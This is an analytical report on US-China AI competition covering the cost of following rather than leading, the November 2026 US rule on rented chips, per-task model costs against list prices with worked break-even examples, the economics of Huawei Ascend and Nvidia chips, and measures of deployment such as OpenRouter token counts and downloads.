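Any developer can use published research without access to a rival's model. Meituan based LongCat's attention on a method that DeepSeek had published, and set out to fix two of its weaknesses. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method from papers by other researchers in 2024 and 2025, because it made training faster and more stable. Chinese developers therefore learn from each other as well as from American companies, and they would still have this research if they were cut off from American models.

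### Why following is cheaper than leading

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. The rest goes into testing designs and data, training small trial versions and post-training. Suppose the final run takes one unit of computing power and everything else takes four. A developer that can skip half of the other work, because it knows what succeeded elsewhere, needs three units in total instead of five, or two if it can skip three-quarters.

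Even a few hints about another developer's methods can save a lot of work. When OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length gave much better results, other developers knew the idea was worth pursuing before they knew the details. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, Meituan's model team has existed only since 2023 and released its first model in late 2025. A team that young could hardly have built a 1.6-trillion-parameter model so soon if it had needed to discover the methods itself.

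This advantage shrinks as a developer approaches the frontier, because there are fewer answers left to copy. It can explain why Chinese models stay only a few months behind, but it is no reason to expect them to take the lead.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The American rule of 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", in the words of the US export-control agency, BIS (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China.

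Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, counting those in linked data centres. A training run like K3's on that many chips at 30% utilisation would take from a year and a half to more than three years, depending on the number format. Small experiments would still be possible.

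Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future American chips, but some customers and suppliers have not waited. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the research firm of the same name has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Nvidia had already tightened its own policy. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a 51% non-Chinese quota for the company's cloud partners.

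Moonshot seems especially exposed. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to The Business Times' sources. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A longer interval between releases increases the average lag, even if each new model launches as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose China has only one serious AI developer, and its models launch three months behind the frontier. If it releases a model every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions nine months as an upper limit.

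The actual increase could be smaller. Moonshot has competitors that release models at other times, and it improved K3 within three months through post-training alone. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and use foreign data centres for inference, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The developers also still have the Nvidia chips already in the country. On the other hand, the new rule arrived at about the same time as the safeguards against distillation. Developers have less computing power as a result of the rule, and those that can no longer copy worked solutions need more of it to find their own.

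### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Some analysts think export controls backfire because developers with few chips have to find better methods. Cunningham argues that controls raise Chinese developers' costs but increasingly shape how they build models rather than whether they can. V4 supports this view. With its attention mechanism, DeepSeek cut the computation for very long texts by almost three-quarters within five months of releasing V3.2, a bigger gain than most new chips bring. Z.ai says its latest model, GLM-5.4, matches models with two to three trillion parameters although it has only 750 billion. It released the model four days after the new rule took effect, so any shortages that influenced the design must have come before the rule.

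Scarcity probably encourages this work, but that doesn't make it an advantage. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. Americans have about five times as much computing power as the Chinese, so Chinese methods would have to be about five times as efficient to cancel out the difference. Chinese developers would also have to keep that lead in efficiency, which is difficult when they publish their methods. American companies are short of chips too, so they have good reason to adopt any method that saves computing power.

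Chinese developers' choices suggest that they would rather have the chips. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack has risen to $2.8 million, which few companies would pay if having less computing power were an advantage.

Cunningham estimates that a developer that can't get Nvidia chips could run a mostly domestic programme to build a model like K3 if it had 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for most of a year. DeepSeek alone could take half of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026, so only a few companies could try. A programme that started in early 2027 would finish when K3 was well over a year old.

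## Whether lower prices make up for weaker performance

In September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost less than a third as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But when Artificial Analysis ran both models through its Intelligence Index at their lowest effort setting, which limits how much a model reasons, K3 cost $1.15 per task and Astra $0.82. At those prices, K3 must have used almost five times as many tokens. K3 also scored lower at the highest effort setting, with 44 to Astra's 53.

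A model with the lowest list price, which is what its developer charges per million tokens, can still have the highest total cost. The cost per completed task covers all the tokens the model uses, including those in failed attempts. The total cost also includes staff time for checking the work, repairing mistakes and keeping the system running.

### List prices in autumn 2026

Price comparisons often set a cheap Chinese model against the most expensive American one. American companies also sell cheaper models, which are usually closer in ability to the cheap Chinese ones. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

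| Model | Country | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | US | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | US | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | US | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | US | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | China | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Meta Muse | US | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | US | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | China | 0.66 | 1.98 |
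| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | China | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | US | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The GPT prices come from OpenAI. The Claude, Gemini and Muse prices come from CloudZero, a company that helps businesses control their computing costs. K3 costs 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol, and the cheapest model in the table is American.

DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak times (01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays), according to its *Models & Pricing*. Those are working hours in China. American offices pay the lower rate throughout the working day, while European ones pay the higher rate for part of the morning.

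AI agents reread the same text many times, so their costs can depend more on the price of cached input than on either price in the table. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached tokens for V4.1 Flash off-peak (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*), and OpenAI charges $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna. Input for 1,000 requests like those in DeepSeek's December sample (98,000 tokens each, 97.2% of them cached) would cost about $0.70 with V4.1 Flash off-peak, $1.40 with V4.1 Flash at peak and $1.23 with Luna, so V4.1 Flash would be cheaper only off-peak.

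### A worked example

Suppose a strong model costs $0.90 per attempt at a task and succeeds 90% of the time. A weaker model succeeds 75% of the time. It costs a third as much per token but uses 1.5 times as many tokens, so each attempt costs $0.45.

If software can recognise a failure and simply try again, a model with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average. With a cost of $c$ per attempt, a completed task costs $c/p$. That is $1.00 for the strong model and $0.60 for the weak one. The saving disappears when

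$$\frac{0.45}{p} = 1.00, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 45\%$$

The weak model could therefore fail more than half the time and still be cheaper.

Now suppose that a person has to repair each failure, at a cost of $20 in staff time. The expected cost is $c + 20(1-p)$, which comes to $2.90 for the strong model and $5.45 for the weak one. The break-even point is

$$0.45 + 20(1-p) = 2.90, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 87.75\%$$

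The weak model is now worth using only if its success rate is within about two percentage points of the strong model's. Even if it were free, it would have to succeed 85.5% of the time. At its actual success rate of 75%, it saves money only if a repair costs less than $3, or three minutes of work at $60 an hour.

Many companies fall between these cases, because the model can try again but a person has to check every attempt. If each check costs $5, the weak model needs a success rate of 83% to break even.

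If a model fails at the same tasks every time, retrying them just wastes tokens. A company can avoid this by giving each task to the cheap model once and passing the failures to the strong one. In the example, this costs $0.45 per task plus a quarter of $1.00, or $0.70, which is 30% less than using the strong model for everything. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because the tasks the cheap model fails are probably harder for the strong one too.

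PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) makes a similar calculation with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and Grok 4.5 costs $0.19. PitchBook puts the cost of a failure at $17, so Grok's $0.41 saving would disappear if its success rate were 2.4 percentage points lower than Claude's. Both models are American, and the same calculation applies to a choice between two of Anthropic's own models.

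### CAISI's cost comparisons

In its April 2026 evaluation, CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model of similar ability. It ruled out American models that did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then added up what each model cost to run on the tasks both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

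List prices alone could not show which model was cheaper, because V4 Pro charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but 23% less for output and a fifth as much for cached input. CAISI's method leaves out money spent on failed attempts, though this probably makes little difference here because the two models had similar overall ratings. The comparison also excludes both held-out tests. CAISI's method could not handle PortBench's scoring, and the GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2 had technical problems.

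CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's earlier models. In September 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't tell from them exactly how much DeepSeek improved, but it gained the cost advantage within about seven months.

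The April result soon went out of date too. In May, Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that DeepSeek would keep V4 Pro at a quarter of its original price. At that price, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. In August DeepSeek raised its prices, so that at peak times V4 Pro's output cost 14% more than the price CAISI had used and its cached input cost three times as much. By November OpenAI was charging a ninth as much for GPT-6 Luna's output as it had for GPT-5.4 mini's.

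### The cost of running Artificial Analysis's index

Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running each model on the Intelligence Index. The figure is an average over all tasks, including those the model failed, so the fair comparison is between models with similar scores. These results are from July, except DeepSeek's.

| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
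| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (early August) | China | 50 | $0.03 |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, based on their list prices. K3 was 48% cheaper per task, a larger saving than the list prices suggest. However, it was only 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points lower. Grok 4.5 scored three points lower than K3 but cost a third as much. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until Luna and Muse Spark undercut it within a single week.

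DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored nearly the same as Luna at about a seventh of the cost, and Willison describes it as alone at the cheap end of the chart. It probably lost that price advantage within weeks. OpenAI cut all of Luna's token prices by 80% on 30 July, which would reduce Luna's cost to about 4 cents per task. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, and V4 Flash would now cost 7 to 13 cents per task if all its charges rose as much as its output price.

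A model's cost per task can also rise while its list price stays the same. Z.ai charged as much for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, but the new model used 43,000 output tokens per task instead of 26,000, which raised the cost per task from $0.25 to $0.46, according to June figures in *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*. By July the cost for GLM-5.2 had fallen to $0.32, so small differences between models on this measure don't mean much. Token use rose even more with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that on office tasks it took 64 steps where its predecessor took 14, and read 15 times as many tokens because each step sends the whole history again, though its results also improved a great deal.

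American models vary just as much. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had identical list prices in September and tied on the index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable. A buyer can often save money without changing models. Lowering Astra's effort setting from "max" to "high" reduced the text it wrote by 53% but lowered its score only from 57 to 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

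During the autumn, American developers took over most of the best combinations of performance and price. Artificial Analysis tracks the models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. In early September, those models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 17 November, OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models held most of the places on the list.

### Evidence from companies that switched

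There is little good evidence from companies that have switched from an American model to a Chinese one. The closest is Mozilla's developer survey, which compared the problems reported by developers who had given up open models with those reported by developers who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost about equally often but differed on problems with the daily work of running the models. This fits the worked example, in which staff time matters more than tokens, but the survey covers open models from every country and relies on developers' own accounts rather than spending data.

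Half of the developers in the survey used both open and closed models. Many companies therefore don't need to choose a single supplier and can keep the expensive model for work that needs it.

Switching also has a fixed cost, because a company has to test the new model, rewrite its instructions and add safety filters. If that takes 200 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and the new model saves $0.40 per task as in the retry example, the company breaks even after 50,000 tasks. It may have to repeat some of this work when the supplier changes its models. In September DeepSeek announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, but dropped the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire its K2 models by the end of December 2026. Output cost $4 per million tokens on K2.6 and costs $15 on K3, so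 customers who chose Kimi for its price must now pay more or find another host.

### Chip performance per dollar

A lower price can make up for a weaker chip only if the price falls by at least the same proportion as the useful work the chip does. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar.

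Neither specification measures how much work a chip completes, so the next table combines Epoch AI's prices with Cunningham's estimates of real performance. It gives the cost of a job on 950DTs as a multiple of its cost on B300s. The last column uses the price of about $35,000 that Chinese sellers were quoting in September.

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one B300 | Relative cost at $20,000 | Relative cost at $35,000 |
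|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| FP4 speed on paper | 6.75 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.6 to 4.4 |
| Training | 8 to 10 | 4 to 5 | 7 to 8.8 |

A 950DT would have to sell for about $8,000 to $13,000 to match the B300 on cost for inference, and about $4,000 to $5,000 for training. The inference price is higher because inference depends more on memory speed, where the 950DT trails least, while training depends more on arithmetic and utilisation. These figures exclude networking and buildings, which probably add more to the cost of a Huawei system because it needs more chips.

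Huawei does better on energy, at least for inference. Cunningham estimates that its 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and about a third as much as Huawei's older Ascend 910C. In Cunningham's model, about three 950DTs do the inference work of one GB300, so each draws about a third of the power. Matching a GB300 in training takes eight to ten 950DTs. If they draw the same power during training as during inference, training on them would use roughly two and a half to three and a half times as much energy as on Nvidia's chips.

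Equal energy use does little to offset the chips' cost. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts all year uses about $1,400 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with a purchase price of $20,000 or $40,000.

### Whether low prices will last

In 2026 Chinese developers raised many of their prices, while OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models. The table tracks the price of a million output tokens. Ranges run from the off-peak price to the peak price.

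| Model line | Price over time |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.48 in April, $0.87 in May, $1.98–3.96 in August |
| DeepSeek Flash | $0.28 before August, $0.66–1.32 in August, $0.60–1.20 in September |
| Kimi | $4 for K2.6, $15 for K3 |
| OpenAI Luna | $6 in early July, $1.20 from 30 July, $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI Terra | $15 in early July, $12 from 30 July, $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| OpenAI Sol | $30 in early August, $20 from 21 August, $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol |

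Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called DeepSeek's August increase a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. The 1,100% increase applies to cached input at peak times, which rose from 0.36 to 4.4 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek's prices were still far below the top American ones. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) compares V4 Flash's new peak price of $1.32 with $50 for Claude Fable 5. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which was much closer to V4 Flash in ability, cost $1.20.

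The chip shortage is one likely reason for the price increase. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* says demand for computing was growing faster than supply. The new American rule on rented chips could worsen the shortage and push prices up further.

Better design, by contrast, pushes prices down. In September, DeepSeek (2026) said that V4.1 Flash cost less to serve and that the company was passing on the savings. The new model's output was 9% cheaper than V4 Flash's in August, but still cost more than twice as much as before the price increase.

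*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes OpenAI's July price cuts to greater efficiency. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs it and helped lower the cost of serving it by 20%. That saving alone would not account for an 80% cut to Luna's price, so OpenAI must have made other savings or accepted a lower margin. A listing in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes Sol's August cut as promotional, but the models that replaced Sol were cheaper still. The price of output from OpenAI's best available model, however, rose from $30 per million tokens in July to $40 in November.

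Published weights protect buyers from the developer's price increases, because other hosts can offer the same model. On 26 November, the marketplace OpenRouter offered V4 Flash for $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). That was about a quarter of DeepSeek's own off-peak price in August. The protection is less useful to a company that needs a stable budget. OpenRouter's listed output price for V4.1 Flash moved between 11 and 60 cents within ten days in November. Hosts also have to pay for their chips, and these prices may not cover the sellers' costs.

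Over several years, the price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than these changes suggest. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds each year. Even if Chinese list prices keep rising, a buyer who is satisfied with today's quality will probably pay less for it next year. The Chinese discount is less certain to last, because it also depends on what American developers charge for their small models.

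### Which buyers and tasks gain from a lower price

A low price makes up for weaker performance when failures cost little to fix or when the two models are almost equally good at the task. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on the PUMaC mathematics problems, so a buyer with similar work would keep the whole saving. On the SWE-Bench software repairs, it was seven points behind. If paying someone to fix each failure costs $20, that gap adds $1.40 per task, so V4 Pro has to save at least that much on tokens. On the hacking exercises, the 39-point gap would add $7.80. Even Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the July table, cost only $2.75 per task, so a cheaper model could hardly save $7.80 on tasks of that length.

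Graylin's argument that customers won't pay 10 to 20 times more for a model that is 1 or 2% better depends on how much failures cost to fix in a given kind of work. Suppose the cheap model costs 3 cents per task, the better one succeeds two percentage points more often, and each failure costs $20 to fix. The better model then saves an average of 40 cents per task in repairs. That justifies a price 10 times higher, which adds 27 cents per task, but not one 20 times higher, which adds 57 cents. If software can catch the failures and try again, neither price is worth paying.

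Buyers gain most from lower prices when they have a lot of work that software can check, such as code with good tests or data extracted into a fixed format. Agents that reread long histories can also be cheap to run on DeepSeek's models, especially outside Chinese working hours. Being able to wait for results doesn't favour either side much, because Moonshot takes 40% off its standard price for work that isn't urgent and OpenAI gives the same discount to customers who can wait eight hours.

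But for many of these buyers, a small American model is now just as good a bargain. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)* lists scores on a later version of the index of 38 for GPT-5.6 Luna at full effort and 34 for Kimi K3 at its lowest effort. Luna's average price per token was about a thirteenth of K3's. K3 can do better at full effort, but a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model would have little reason to choose it. Companies that want to run a model themselves have a stronger reason to choose K3, because OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's weights.

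Which chip to choose depends mostly on what a company is allowed to buy. A company that can buy B300s at $40,000 would save nothing by choosing 950DTs, even for inference at Epoch AI's lower price. Chinese companies cannot legally import B300s, so many will pay $35,000 for a 950DT if the work it does is worth more than that to them. They are more likely to get their money's worth from inference than from training.

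## Whether wide deployment makes up for weaker performance

In the week to 22 November 2026, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 80.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. The three American models among the nine most used processed 19.2 trillion in total. But Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending on software implementation, the category where OpenRouter's customers spend the most. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), so no DeepSeek model ranked above third.

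Some analysts argue that wide use can make up for weaker performance, because products improve faster when many people use them. Whether China leads in use depends on what one counts.

### Different ways to count deployment

Deployment scale means how widely people use a product. Measures for models include downloads of the weights, the number of derived models (versions that other developers have adapted), and token counts, which measure how much text a model reads and writes. Other measures are the number of users, paying customers or, for hardware, installed chips.

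| Measure | Comparison | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face were Chinese (late 2025) | China |
| Derived models | Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000, the most of any model family (end of 2025) | China |
| Tokens | 111 trillion a week for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, among OpenRouter's top nine (November 2026) | China |
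| Website visits | 5.7 billion for ChatGPT and 451 million for DeepSeek (December 2025) | US |
| Spending on software implementation | 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on OpenRouter (November 2026) | US |
| Sales of AI chips in China | About 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia (forecast for 2026) | China |

The figures for downloads, derived models and visits come from Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) also gives the fullest argument that wide use makes up for weaker models.

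### Downloads and derived models

In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A download is free, and it can lead to anything from five minutes of testing to a service with a million users.

A developer can top the download rankings without earning any money from the downloads. At the end of 2025, the leader in Luong's ranking was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had made by further training an Alibaba Qwen model that ranked fifth. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Qwen's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone adapt a model and sell the result without paying the original developer. Alibaba's work therefore helped a competitor, and neither company earned money from the downloads themselves.

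Some Chinese developers now ask their largest users to pay. Companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million, and MiniMax has a similar threshold for its M3 model. Lambert points out that courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

Qwen's 100,000 derived models include compressed copies and blends of existing models, so they represent far fewer separate products. They do show that developers find Qwen convenient to build on. Airbnb, for example, uses it for customer service.

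Luong also cites a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who roughly estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That seems too high for start-ups as a whole. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models from any country, so nearly all of those developers would have to use Chinese ones. The estimate is more believable as a share of the start-ups that build on open models.

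### Tokens on OpenRouter

Chinese models have led American ones in OpenRouter's weekly rankings since the spring of 2026. The table shows token counts, in trillions, for three weeks in the autumn.

| Week in 2026 | Whole platform | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

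The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October ones from Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The Chinese and American figures don't add up to the platform's total, although news reports often present such figures as national totals. In November they covered only the top nine models, and less popular models processed the other 80 trillion tokens. If all of those models were American, China would still lead, but by 111 trillion to 99 trillion rather than by the six to one in the rankings.

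Most of these tokens come from AI agents. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. Because an agent resends its history with every step, its average request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's request. One agent request therefore adds as many tokens to the total as about 25 human ones.

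Use has also grown much faster than spending. Between early January and late November, paid tokens rose 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). The average price fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and Chinese developers account for at least 83% of the tokens those models process.

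OpenRouter's data leave out most of the market, including people who use ChatGPT or ByteDance's Doubao, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and change models, so they are probably more price-conscious than most buyers.

### Users in China and elsewhere

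American companies received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate cited by Luong. AI agents were one exception. The Chinese company Qihoo 360's agent site had 189 million visits that December, while the leading American one had 13.5 million. These figures exclude phone apps. They are also a year old, so the American lead may have changed considerably.

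China probably had more AI users than the United States, although a smaller share of its people used AI. Microsoft estimated adoption in the second half of 2025 at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States. China has about four times as many people, so those rates would give it more than twice as many users, but Microsoft's data for China were less complete.

Mozilla's survey offers mixed evidence on developing countries. Developers used open models more than closed ones in every region except South America and Western Europe, but the survey doesn't separate Chinese models from others. Running a model still requires expensive chips, even when its weights are free. In South Asia, 28% of developers named computing costs as an obstacle, and 39% named security, privacy or compliance.

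### Huawei's share at home and its limited exports

Huawei said in September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but it based this on its own data. Eric Xu conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

Outside estimates from the research firm Bernstein support him. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and it expected Nvidia to fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei rose to 50%. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls.

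These shares cover one year's sales, so they leave out older Nvidia chips that are still running. In ChinaTalk's count of the computing power inside China, foreign chips supplied half and Huawei's about two-fifths. Market share is also a poor guide to which chips customers would choose freely, because Washington restricts Nvidia's sales and Beijing encourages companies to buy domestic chips.

Huawei has put off a full expansion abroad because of the shortage at home. The Straits Times had named Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring. Xu said that a few countries had strong demand and that Huawei was running tests and supplying small quantities, mainly to customers who can't get other chips or want an alternative. He expects supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and possibly later in China. Until then, Huawei will have to give up sales at home to sell more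 chips abroad.

### The "two loops" argument

The case for deployment rests on three premises:

1. Wide use produces feedback, loyal developers and industrial data.
2. These make the next product better.
3. The improvement is worth more than a lead in capability.

Luong describes two loops through which this could happen. In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it and publish their versions, and everyone builds on those. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and said the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. Developers save the cost of pre-training, and new companies can attract staff and investors by publishing a popular model.

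The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to its production line, where cameras and sensors record data that isn't available on the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then do more of the work and produce more data. A small model doesn't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to slow this loop.

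China has the world's largest manufacturing industry, and its government supports AI. Some regions have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and companies can list data as an asset in their accounts. Luong concludes that China could gain a lasting advantage in industry even if its best models continue to trail American ones.

### How much feedback reaches the developer

Publishing a model's weights spreads its use, but the developer loses much of the feedback. When an American company runs Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot doesn't see the questions, the answers or the mistakes. It can learn from bug reports and from adapted versions that people publish, but so can its competitors. A developer that keeps its weights private receives every request, although its contracts with businesses often forbid it to train on them.

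Even on a developer's own service, token counts overstate how much the developer can learn from the traffic. In DeepSeek's December sample, more than 97% of the input was text the system had already processed. If traffic on OpenRouter is similar, V4.1 Flash's 80.5 trillion weekly tokens include only a few trillion new ones.

The record so far doesn't suggest the digital loop is very strong. Chinese models have led in downloads since August 2025, but their lag was about three months in both mid-2025 and December 2026. The lag might have grown without the loop, because American developers have about five times as much computing power and their progress has sped up.

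Wide use has not guaranteed American developers the strongest model either. OpenAI's ChatGPT had by far the most visitors at the end of 2025, but a year later Anthropic had the strongest public model.

### Whether developers stay

Developers on OpenRouter change models quickly. In the first week of December 2025, the most popular model was Grok 4.1 Fast, with 12% of all tokens. A year later, no Grok model was in the top nine. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led in early October 2026 with 41 trillion tokens a week, but by October 25 a newer DeepSeek version had taken first place, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Low prices could explain why DeepSeek stayed on top as well as loyalty could.

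OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is for most companies. A business that has trained its own version of Qwen would have to repeat that work to switch to another model. But it can keep using its old version indefinitely, so its loyalty may bring Alibaba neither revenue nor data.

Loyalty matters more for chips, because switching can mean rewriting and testing a lot of software. Geopolitechs describes a possible future in which Chinese developers depend on domestic software and no longer need Nvidia. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence from China was helping competitors gain customers and developers.

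Wide use should also improve Huawei's chips more directly than it improves an open-weight model. An engineer whose program crashes on an Ascend has a good reason to report the fault or fix it, wherever the chip is. The Ascend software that DeepSeek published in September lets programmers use the same Python commands on Ascend and Nvidia chips. Other companies can reuse it instead of each solving the same problems.

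Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, told reporters in September that the software gap had shrunk greatly in 18 months. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that developers still find CANN much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. But Liao's explanation, that leading developers now write more of their code in new languages that depend less on CUDA, is plausible.

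Better tools will help Huawei win customers while Nvidia is mostly absent, but they also make it harder for Huawei to keep them. If a program runs on both kinds of chip, its owner can move to Huawei this year and back to Nvidia when the rules allow it.

### The chips needed to serve more users

Serving more users also takes more chips. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter in late November was about 11.5 trillion tokens a day. By Cunningham's estimates for the similar V4 Flash, handling that much would take between two-thirds and all of the 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly allocated to DeepSeek, which the company could otherwise use for post-training.

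Other companies handle some of this traffic, which reduces the load on DeepSeek's chips. But those companies then collect most of the revenue and see the requests. A developer short of chips therefore can't easily get the full benefit of wide use.

Large training projects also compete for chips. Huawei says a training cluster of 256,000 Ascend cards is being set up and tested. That would take four-fifths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although deliveries may continue into 2027. Xu expects Chinese developers to train many models on the 950DT from 2027. This would give Huawei feedback from difficult jobs, which is the feedback CANN needs most, but leave fewer chips for serving users.

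### Data from factories and robots

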